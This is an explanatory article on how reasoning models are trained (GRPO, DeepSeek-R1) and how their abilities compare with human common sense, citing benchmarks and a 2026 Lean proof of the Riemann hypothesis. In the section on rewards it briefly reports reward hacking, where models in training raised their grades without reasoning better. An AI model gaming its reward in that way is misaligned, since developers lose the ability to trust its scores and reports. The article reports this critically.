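# Reasoning models and human common sense: how AI systems trained to think at length differ from everyday human reasoning

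## What are reasoning models, and what is common sense?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving an answer. Developers train it mainly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Common sense is the knowledge of objects, people and situations that most adults share, and the ability to apply it unprompted. Reasoning models now solve some problems that experts had failed to solve for generations, but they still sometimes miss questions that most people find easy.

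On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that he found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later it had passed all the checks set out in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

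The easy question, from early the same year, is whether someone who wants to wash their car and lives 50 metres from the car wash should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a post on the social network Mastodon, whose author had put it to four chatbots, including Claude. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. That Claude model was older than the one that produced the proof, so the two examples come from different models. Still, one might expect a system that can write a page of correct algebra to recognise that the car has to be at the car wash.

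### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. "Carrot" may be a single token, while a rarer word splits into several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. After "She pulled the pin out of the carrot, and it left a", most of the probability might fall on "hole", a little on "mark" and almost none on "Tuesday". The software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the lengthened text. The probability of a whole passage of $n$ tokens is therefore a product of single predictions:

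$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The model produces each new token with one pass through a transformer, the network design that nearly all such models use. The network turns every token into a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates these lists in turn. Within each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions in the text into the current one, and another operation transforms each list separately. The final layer produces the probabilities for the next token from the list at the last position. The numbers computed along the way are called the model's activations.

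The number of layers is the same for every token, so each pass contains the same number of successive steps whether the next token is a comma or the solution to an equation. A model that must answer in its first token has one pass to find the answer, but writing a trace first gives it a pass for each token in the trace.

Developers first train the network only to predict text. They run it over an enormous body of text and, after each prediction, adjust its internal weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. (Formally, they minimise the average of $-\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$.) The result is a base model, which continues text without aiming to be helpful. Given an exam question, it may produce the answer or more exam questions, since both are common in its training text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. To make a reasoning model, developers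 add a stage that rewards the model when its written reasoning ends in an answer that a program verifies as correct.

### What a trace looks like

Suppose a user asks how many nights a hotel stay lasts from 27 February to 2 March 2028. A trace might run as follows (this one is invented, and much shorter than most):

> The 27th to the 28th is one night, the 28th to 1 March is two, and 1 to 2 March is three, so the answer is three nights. Wait, 2028 divides by four, so it is a leap year and February has 29 days. The nights are then 27 to 28 February, 28 to 29 February, 29 February to 1 March, and 1 to 2 March, which makes four. I can check this by day of the year. 27 February is day 58 and 2 March is day 31 + 29 + 2 = 62, so the difference is also 4.

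The answer that follows would be a single line, "four nights." The trace and the answer are both made of tokens that the same network produced one pass at a time. Once "day 58" is in the text, it is part of the input to every later pass, so the model can use it three lines down. The word "wait" sounds like a person catching a mistake. It may mark the point where the computation changed course, or it may be a phrase that training happened to reward, and nobody can tell which from the words alone.

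Many models have a thinking mode, a setting in which they write a reasoning trace before answering. The same model can perform quite differently on the same test with this mode on or off, so a score means little unless the reader knows which setting produced it.

### From a prompting trick to a standard feature

The trace began as a way of phrasing requests, with no change to the model itself. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described chain-of-thought prompting, in which they showed a model a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out before posing a new problem. Large models then wrote out their own steps and solved more arithmetic word problems. The same year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that for many problems it was enough to tell the model to think step by step.

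OpenAI trained this habit into o1, which it released as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December. The difference was clearest in mathematics. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school pupils, ordinary models of the period usually solved under 30% of the problems, while models with trained reasoning solved between 50% and 80%, at ten or more times the cost. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 for less money, and described how it had trained the model. A month later OpenAI said its new GPT-4.5 would be its last model without a chain of thought. These systems are now of only historical interest, and their successors may not share the failures researchers found in them.

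By late 2026 the leading models routinely write a trace, and the open question is how long it should be. Users can often adjust how much a model thinks. Anthropic's guide to the model it released in November, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, advises users to adjust the effort level if easy requests take too long. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, Jozefiak (2026), in *I Maxed Out Fable 5 and Regretted It*, lists five levels, from low to max, and describes them as controlling how much the model thinks at each step of a job. Jozefiak tried the highest level first and got a frightening bill and worse code, including a two-line fix that became a rewrite. This is only one user's experience, but it is a reason not to assume that more thinking is always better. Developers also influence how much a model thinks. In *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), the blogger micjm compared models on the same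 practical tasks and found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol used markedly fewer reasoning tokens, relative to the models they were compared with, than earlier versions had. From these token counts, micjm guesses that OpenAI may be trying to control costs.

### The parts of common sense

The usual starting point for describing common sense is a 2015 survey, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus, both at New York University. They opened with questions that they admitted might seem silly, such as whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. They named several basic domains in which people reason without apparent effort: time, space, naive physics (how ordinary objects behave) and naive psychology (what other people want, believe and intend). Their examples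 from language add another part of common sense, working out what a speaker has left unsaid.

The carrot example concerns physics, and the difficulty is deciding how far to generalise. Hardly anyone has learned a rule about pins and carrots, but a broader rule about sharp objects and holes must also cover a finger pushed through a knitted mitten, and a pin dipped in water, where the hole fills at once. Spatial knowledge includes the fact that a basketball rolls smoothly in any direction, but an American football does so only with its long axis horizontal. Knowledge of time lets anyone who hears that Mozart was born before Beethoven and died younger conclude that Mozart died first. Such inferences about time reduce to a few inequalities, and Davis and Marcus considered them largely solved for a program that received the dates in formal notation, but not for one that had to extract them from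 ordinary prose.

Their social example comes from *The Godfather*. A film producer, Woltz, wakes to find the severed head of his horse in his bed, and viewers understand within a second or two that Hagen, who works for a Mafia family, has sent a threat. The inference they make in that time is surprisingly deep: Hagen foresaw that Woltz would realise that Hagen had arranged this to make Woltz realise that he could be next.

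Davis and Marcus borrowed a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd to show how readers fill in what a text leaves unsaid: "The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the council. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. Readers can tell because they know what councils and demonstrators are usually like, so the writer doesn't need to explain it.

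Davis and Marcus added that people have put little of this knowledge into words and can learn little by introspection about how they reason with it. That was one reason to doubt that a program could pick up common sense from text. In 2015 they considered the horse's-head inference far beyond anything in AI. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, written around the end of 2024, they still judged the problem unsolved. Among other things, they cited an OpenAI model whose answer seemed to imply that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth. They argued that individual mistakes could be fixed but new ones kept appearing. Much stronger systems have since replaced the ones they assessed both times, so only recent tests can settle whether their later judgment still holds.

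### Knowing a fact and applying it

The definition of common sense includes both having knowledge and using it unprompted, and a system can do the first without the second. Davis and Marcus imagined a robot waiter that picks up a wine glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom. Hardly any text warns against serving wine in such a glass, and they supposed that an intelligent robot would not store this fact but would infer it when needed. The hard part is recognizing when it is needed. A system might answer correctly when asked whether guests object to cockroaches, but still pour the wine if nobody asks.

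*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) separates the halves more directly. The researchers wrote 1,145 requests with impossible premises, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a calculation. A correct response had to point out the impossibility and decline to produce a plan. Models quite often mentioned the problem but carried out the request anyway. When the researchers took these cases from four models and asked only about the underlying facts, without the original task, more than 90% of the responses were correct.

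In the cases this figure covers, the models mostly had the knowledge they needed. However, the first response in each of these cases had already mentioned the obstacle, so a high rate of recovery is roughly what one would expect. The figure does not show what the models knew in the many cases where they calculated an answer without expressing any doubt. The results also cannot be used to estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use, because the researchers kept the requests that a strong model had failed and rewrote those it had not. The experiment does establish that a wrong answer to an everyday question is weak evidence that the model lacks a relevant fact.

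### Fast and slow thought

Psychologists often divide human thinking into two kinds of process. One is fast, automatic and effortless, as when a person recognises a face. The other is slow and deliberate, as when a person multiplies 17 by 24, and it strains working memory. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised them as System 1 and System 2. A standard illustration is the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs ten cents. Checking shows that the total would then be $1.20, and that the ball must cost five cents.

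Thinking mode puts the same weights through the same kind of pass as an immediate answer, but many more times, with the model's own text to read back. Comparing immediate answers to System 1 and thinking mode to System 2 can be a helpful analogy, but the network has no second system to switch on. (How separate the two processes are in people is disputed.) A trace can also run to many thousands of tokens, all of which later passes can use, so it is more like working on paper than in the head. People seem to handle most everyday matters with fast thinking and reserve slow thinking for things like algebra, whereas a model that answers at once may state a theorem correctly and get a question about an errand wrong.

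The car wash question is a small test of the analogy. The wrong answer looks like a typical fast error, in which a conspicuous number prompts an obvious reply, and writing a trace ought to catch it. But *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which writes a trace by design, gave the correct answer, "drive", in only two runs out of ten, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small older model built for quick replies, gave it in all ten. One question cannot show what traces do in general, but this result does show that a model that writes out its thinking may not have done what a person does on stopping to think.

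A comparison between reasoning models and people has to separate three questions that are easily confused. The first is what each gets right, on hard problems and on everyday questions, which tests can measure if people and models take the same ones. The second is how each reaches an answer, since two solvers can agree on an answer and still find different problems difficult or make different kinds of mistakes. The third is whether the reasons each gives actually produced the answer, a question that applies equally to a person's explanation and a model's trace.

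## How is a model trained to think at length, and why does the length help?

Training can turn a language model into a reasoning model without any examples of good reasoning. It requires many problems and a program that checks the answers. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known result. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The program then returns a score, called a verifiable reward, which is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

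In each round, the model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with a reasoning trace and an answer. The attempts differ because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A program then checks only the final answers. The training software adjusts the weights so that the tokens in successful attempts become slightly more probable in the places where they occurred, and the tokens in failed attempts slightly less probable. Over thousands of rounds, ways of writing that tend to lead to right answers become common.

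### Grading attempts against each other

The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt did compared with the others. Many developers calculate it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). ("Policy" is the usual term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model.) If a group of $G$ attempts at one problem earns the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, then attempt $i$ has the advantage

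$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times 0.75}\approx 0.433$. Each right attempt has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433\approx +1.73$, and each wrong one has $(0-0.25)/0.433\approx -0.58$. If only one attempt in eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

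If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is then zero too, so the software adds a tiny number to the denominator.) The model therefore learns only from problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so much of the computation spent on hard problems is wasted. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of 16 attempts will contain no success about 85% of the time, since $0.99^{16}\approx 0.85$, and the model learns nothing from that group.

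Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, whatever it contributed. In the invented hotel trace of the previous section, the miscount of three nights would receive the same advantage as the correction that followed it. Over many attempts, helpful sentences still become more likely, because they occur more often in right attempts than in wrong ones. Useless sentences occur about equally in both, so the advantages they receive roughly cancel.

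An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of similar size to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished attempt. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) add in *DeepSeek-R1* that such predictions are especially hard for long traces, because later text may revise or contradict what came before.

### Keeping each change small

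The model does not write fresh attempts after every change to its weights. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental model behind R1, it collected 8,192 attempts at a time and used them for 16 successive updates. By the last of these, the attempts came from a slightly out-of-date version of the model. GRPO therefore limits how far one batch can move the probabilities. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the current probability of token $t$ in attempt $i$, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Each token then has the score

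$$S_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

GRPO averages this score over the tokens of each attempt, then over the attempts in the group and over the problems. Training adjusts the weights to raise this average. The "clip" function replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer end of the range. If $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.10 in a successful attempt, raising its probability improves the score only until it reaches 0.12. If the attempt failed, lowering the probability improves the score only until it reaches 0.08. Taking the minimum ensures that the full correction still applies if an earlier update moved a token in the wrong direction.

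The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, which at first is the starting model. If $x$ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's, the penalty $D$ is $x-\log x-1$, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. $D$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

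Developers often set these limits loosely. DeepSeek used $\beta=0.001$ for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without tying the model to its starting point. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 for the first reinforcement stage of R1, which lets a probability rise to eleven times its earlier value before the cut-off. A later variant called DAPO has no drift penalty and allows larger rises than falls. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) builds on DAPO with limits of 0.28 upwards and 0.2 downwards.

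### What happened in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Most leading developers publish little about how they train their models, but DeepSeek has given an unusually detailed account. A version of it appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, and Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes it for general readers. DeepSeek built R1-Zero to test how far reinforcement learning alone could go. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights, and skipped the usual step of first training it to imitate worked solutions, because Guo and colleagues suspected that human patterns of reasoning might restrict what the model could discover.

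DeepSeek instructed the model only to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. The problems came from mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. (A computer can check proofs written in a language such as Lean.) Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 steps. DeepSeek put the cost at about $202,000 in rented computing time, excluding the cost of the base model.

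On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy improved most on harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model soon solved over 90% of problems at the three easiest levels and continued to do so, while its accuracy at the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%.

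The traces also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. Guo and colleagues counted words associated with checking work, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In the best-known example, an intermediate version of the model was partway through an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started the problem again.

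DeepSeek presents this as a model developing its own strategies for solving problems. The basic claim holds up, since nobody told the model to check its work and it did so more as training went on. But other things may have contributed. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and length and accuracy jumped. The surge in the word "wait" came at about the same time. Longer attempts would also contain more such words even if the model checked itself no more often per page.

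GRPO itself can favour length. It averages over the tokens in each attempt, so each token counts for less in a longer attempt. If one failed attempt has 1,000 tokens and another has 10,000, each token in the longer one receives a tenth as much penalty, so training does less to suppress long failures. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, credits the work on a variant called Dr. GRPO with finding and removing this bias. It is unclear how much the bias contributed to R1-Zero's long traces.

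It is also unclear how new the self-checking was. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Zichen Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced self-checking phrases before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which it may have learned indirectly. To address this, the company ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model that Alibaba had released before o1, the first reasoning model. After this training, it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. So the gains do not require a base model that has read the traces of earlier reasoning models. They do seem to require a base model with some existing ability, because DeepSeek's first trials, on two other small models,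 produced no meaningful improvement. Those models tended to repeat themselves as their attempts got longer.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-argument. The reward gave the model no reason to avoid this, since a right answer counted the same in any mixture of languages. The model was also poor at following instructions and at ordinary writing. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages, starting again from the base model. Guo and colleagues report scores after each stage, given below as percentages.

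| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1-Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand readable traces | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
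| R1 | Reinforcement learning that also rewards helpful and harmless replies | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The first stage considerably lowered the model's mathematical accuracy, which later stages restored. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. In a trial on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered programming scores. Even after the later stages, R1 scored below R1-Zero on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics contest (78.8% against 88.1%).

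To make the readable examples, DeepSeek collected R1-Zero traces with correct answers and had human annotators rewrite some of them in a natural, conversational style. Another language model then rewrote more traces in the same way, and people checked the results. This editing is one reason an R1 trace can sound like a person thinking. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, but R1 often writes "I", because DeepSeek found that users preferred it. The company warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

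### The reward did not depend on true reasoning

No reward in the training of R1-Zero or R1 depended on whether the steps in a trace were true. The rewards covered the final answer, the format and the language, plus helpfulness and harmlessness in the last stage. The helpfulness score was based only on the text after the trace. The harmlessness score also covered the trace, but it was for detecting dangerous or biased content. A trace with two errors that cancel out therefore gets the same reward as one with no errors.

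DeepSeek tried grading individual steps with a second model, called a process reward model, but dropped the approach for practical reasons. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define, and judging automatically whether a step was correct was even harder. The model in training also tended to find ways to raise its grades without reasoning better, a problem known as reward hacking. The same thing happened with the helpfulness grader, whose scores rose during one experiment while performance on programming contests fell. Grading steps can still help. In *DeepSeekMath*, a small model improved more with step-by-step grades than with grades for the answer alone.

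Scoring only the answers does not show whether the trace affects them, a question covered in a later section. It also limits the method to tasks with checkable answers, which many everyday tasks lack.

### Why more tokens help

A transformer can perform only a fixed number of successive steps in each pass. A layer can do many things at once, but it cannot use results from later layers. Writing a token allows more steps, because the token carries a result from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next. A model with 60 layers can run 60 layers of computation in sequence to produce its first token, and up to 60,000 over a trace of 1,000 tokens.

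Guhao Feng and colleagues made this precise for arithmetic in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023). They considered expressions in arithmetic modulo a prime number, which keeps only the remainder after division by that prime. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 is 1. A longer expression can be worked out one operation at a time:

$$((3+5)\times4-2)\times6=(1\times4-2)\times6=(4-2)\times6=2\times6=5$$

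Each step requires looking up one result in a small table and copying the rest. Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth and width can evaluate expressions of any length if it writes out these steps. If it must answer at once, no fixed depth is enough for all lengths, even if the width grows polynomially with the expression's length. This second result assumes that the number of bits in each of the transformer's internal numbers is proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and that the conjecture $\mathsf{TC}^0\neq\mathsf{NC}^1$ is true. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with gates that count their inputs. $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the depth may grow as the logarithm of the input length.

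William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal asked how the power of a transformer depends on the number of tokens it may write before answering. Their paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), makes the same assumption about precision and slightly generalises one standard component of the network, the normalisation of its activations. For an input of length $n$:

- With no intermediate tokens, the transformer can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$.
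- With a number of tokens proportional to $\log n$, it gains little, and stays within the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory proportional to $\log n$.
- With a number proportional to $n$, it can recognise every regular language. In other words, it can do the work of any machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. If $\mathsf{TC}^0\neq\mathsf{NC}^1$, some of these tasks are impossible without intermediate tokens.
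- With a number that may grow as any polynomial in $n$, it can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Such a machine can track a ball hidden under one of five cups as someone swaps them, because it only has to remember which cup has the ball. If the ball starts under cup 2 and the swaps are 2 with 5, 5 with 1, and 1 with 4, a trace only has to record the ball's position after each swap, "5, 1, 4". A network that must answer immediately has to combine all the swaps within its layers.

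These theorems describe what happens as problems grow indefinitely, and they guarantee only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The limits may not apply to problems of ordinary size. A network could combine 1,000 swaps in only ten rounds by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, and many large models have enough layers for that. So the theorems explain why written steps can help, but not why a model that answers at once would fail a question with only two or three steps, such as the one about the car wash.

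Test-time compute, the computation spent while answering a question, can grow in two ways. A model can write one longer trace, or it can make many separate attempts and take the most common answer. Guo and colleagues compared the two on 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model not trained to reason at length, solved 24.7% with an average of 711. Sixteen attempts by GPT-4o use more tokens than one by R1, but taking a majority vote among them barely improved GPT-4o's score. On the 2024 AIME, a majority vote among 64 attempts raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

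Majority voting cannot help much when the most common answer is wrong, and a separate attempt cannot build on what another attempt found. Within a single long trace, a model can return to an earlier step and correct it. However, R1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than the length of their traces. DeepSeek-V3 is a better match for R1 because it has the same base model, though its later training was more conventional. It scored 39.2% on the same AIME, compared with R1's 79.8%. Majority voting can also be combined with long traces, and it raised R1's score to 86.7%.

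R1 adjusts the length of its traces to the problem. It used fewer than 100 tokens for questions such as 1 + 1, under 7,000 for the easier contest problems and over 18,000 for the hardest. Because a model's longest traces come from the problems it finds hardest, they are often among its least successful. That pattern is not evidence of whether thinking longer would help on a given problem. DeepSeek also observed R1 overthinking simple questions and found that long traces sometimes got stuck on a wrong line of argument.

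### New abilities or more reliable ones?

GRPO can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes. This raises the question of whether the training gives a model new abilities or just makes it use existing ones more reliably. The usual way to investigate this is to give the base model many tries. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

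$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is right, is $1-0.99^{256}\approx 0.92$. To estimate pass@k, researchers have the model attempt each problem $n$ times, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the number $c$ of correct attempts. They then average $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ over all the problems in a test.

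The ranking of two models on this measure can reverse as $k$ increases. Suppose one model solves each of 100 problems 1% of the time, while another always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 30. Their average scores are 1% and 70% on a single attempt, and 92% and 70% at $k=256$.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better for small $k$, but as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on tests of mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$.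 As training went on, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. The base models also already gave reasonable probability to the traces that the trained models produced.

Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model find right answers more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new reasoning, and even narrows the range of problems the model can solve. *DeepSeekMath* had reported similar evidence a year earlier, when reinforcement learning improved the model's majority votes but not its pass@k. The narrowing makes sense given how GRPO works. When a model solves a problem only 1% of the time, a group of its attempts usually contains no successes, so training on that group doesn't reinforce the rare approach that works, while training on other problems makes different approaches more probable.

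Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the traces of a stronger one, does add new patterns. DeepSeek's results fit this. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, while the same base model scored 72.6% after learning to imitate examples produced with R1. Reinforcement learning works only with what the model itself writes, so it lacks the outside information that imitation provides.

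One objection is that a right answer can come from wrong reasoning. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniformly random guesses would include the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case for the base model. These samples are small, but they show that the base model was not simply guessing. The pattern also held for programs, which are harder to guess than numbers because they must pass every test.

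Xumeng Wen and colleagues pressed the objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems, even at large $k$. This suggests that some of the base model's apparent range comes from lucky answers, and that rewarding only the answers still improves the reasoning. But the result depends on another language model to judge the traces, and such judges make mistakes.

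Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept a drift penalty and periodically reset the reference model. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed every attempt. Pass@k rose most where the starting model was weakest. In mathematics, where it was already strong, pass@k sometimes stayed the same or fell. These results show that the narrowing Yue and colleagues observed is not inevitable, but they do not show what reinforcement learning can do with a raw base model, because the starting model had already learned from R1's traces.

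Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues. A curriculum presents problems in a planned order, usually from easier to harder, which could keep giving a model problems that it sometimes solves. Verma, whose book draws on experiments with one or a few graphics processors, agrees with Yue and colleagues in a chapter called "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

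*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model had almost no successes to learn from. The model had 7 billion weights and had read code in Q, a terse programming language from the financial industry. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of 136 Q test problems in five runs. Ordinary GRPO, with partial credit for each test passed, raised its success rate to 5.0%. When the researchers also placed two solved examples before half the training problems and phased them out during training, the success rate reached 26.3%, with no examples shown in the final test.

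Ordinary GRPO mostly taught this model to write valid Q. The share of valid programs rose from 3.1% to 89.1%, but few of them solved the problem. The examples improved training by helping the model produce successes that could then be reinforced. That supports Yue and colleagues' view that the model's own attempts limit what training can achieve, but it also shows that developers can ease this limit with a little outside help. The experiment did not measure pass@k for large $k$, so it cannot show whether the untrained model would have solved some of the problems given enough attempts.

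The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. If a task has 100 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it about once in 38,000 attempts, since $0.9^{100}\approx 0.000027$. If training raises the figure to 99% per step, the model will succeed more than a third of the time. Before that training, the model could do each step most of the time, but it would almost certainly have failed to complete the task in 256 attempts.

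## How strong are reasoning models in mathematics, science, coding and planning?

Reasoning models have gone furthest in mathematics, where a proof is a long task in which every step must be right. The Riemann hypothesis states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. The hypothesis implies the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the expected number. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge announced his proof in four pages and released only Lean code with it, not a paper.

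Alpöge, a number theorist who now works at Anthropic, says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof therefore shows what a strong mathematician and a strong model can do together, but not how far Claude would have got from the problem statement alone.

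In August 2026 Anthropic had described an earlier attempt in which Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but, as a by-product, improved a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude drafted the paper, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the argument, and another employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on a Lean version. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Alpöge released his proof about three months later.

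The main danger with a computer-checked proof is that it may prove a slightly different statement from the intended one. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent programs to compare Alpöge's theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had vetted. They also ran several proof checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

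Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but they are still working out why the proof succeeds. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, with help from three AI systems, that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but does not yet prove any of them outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

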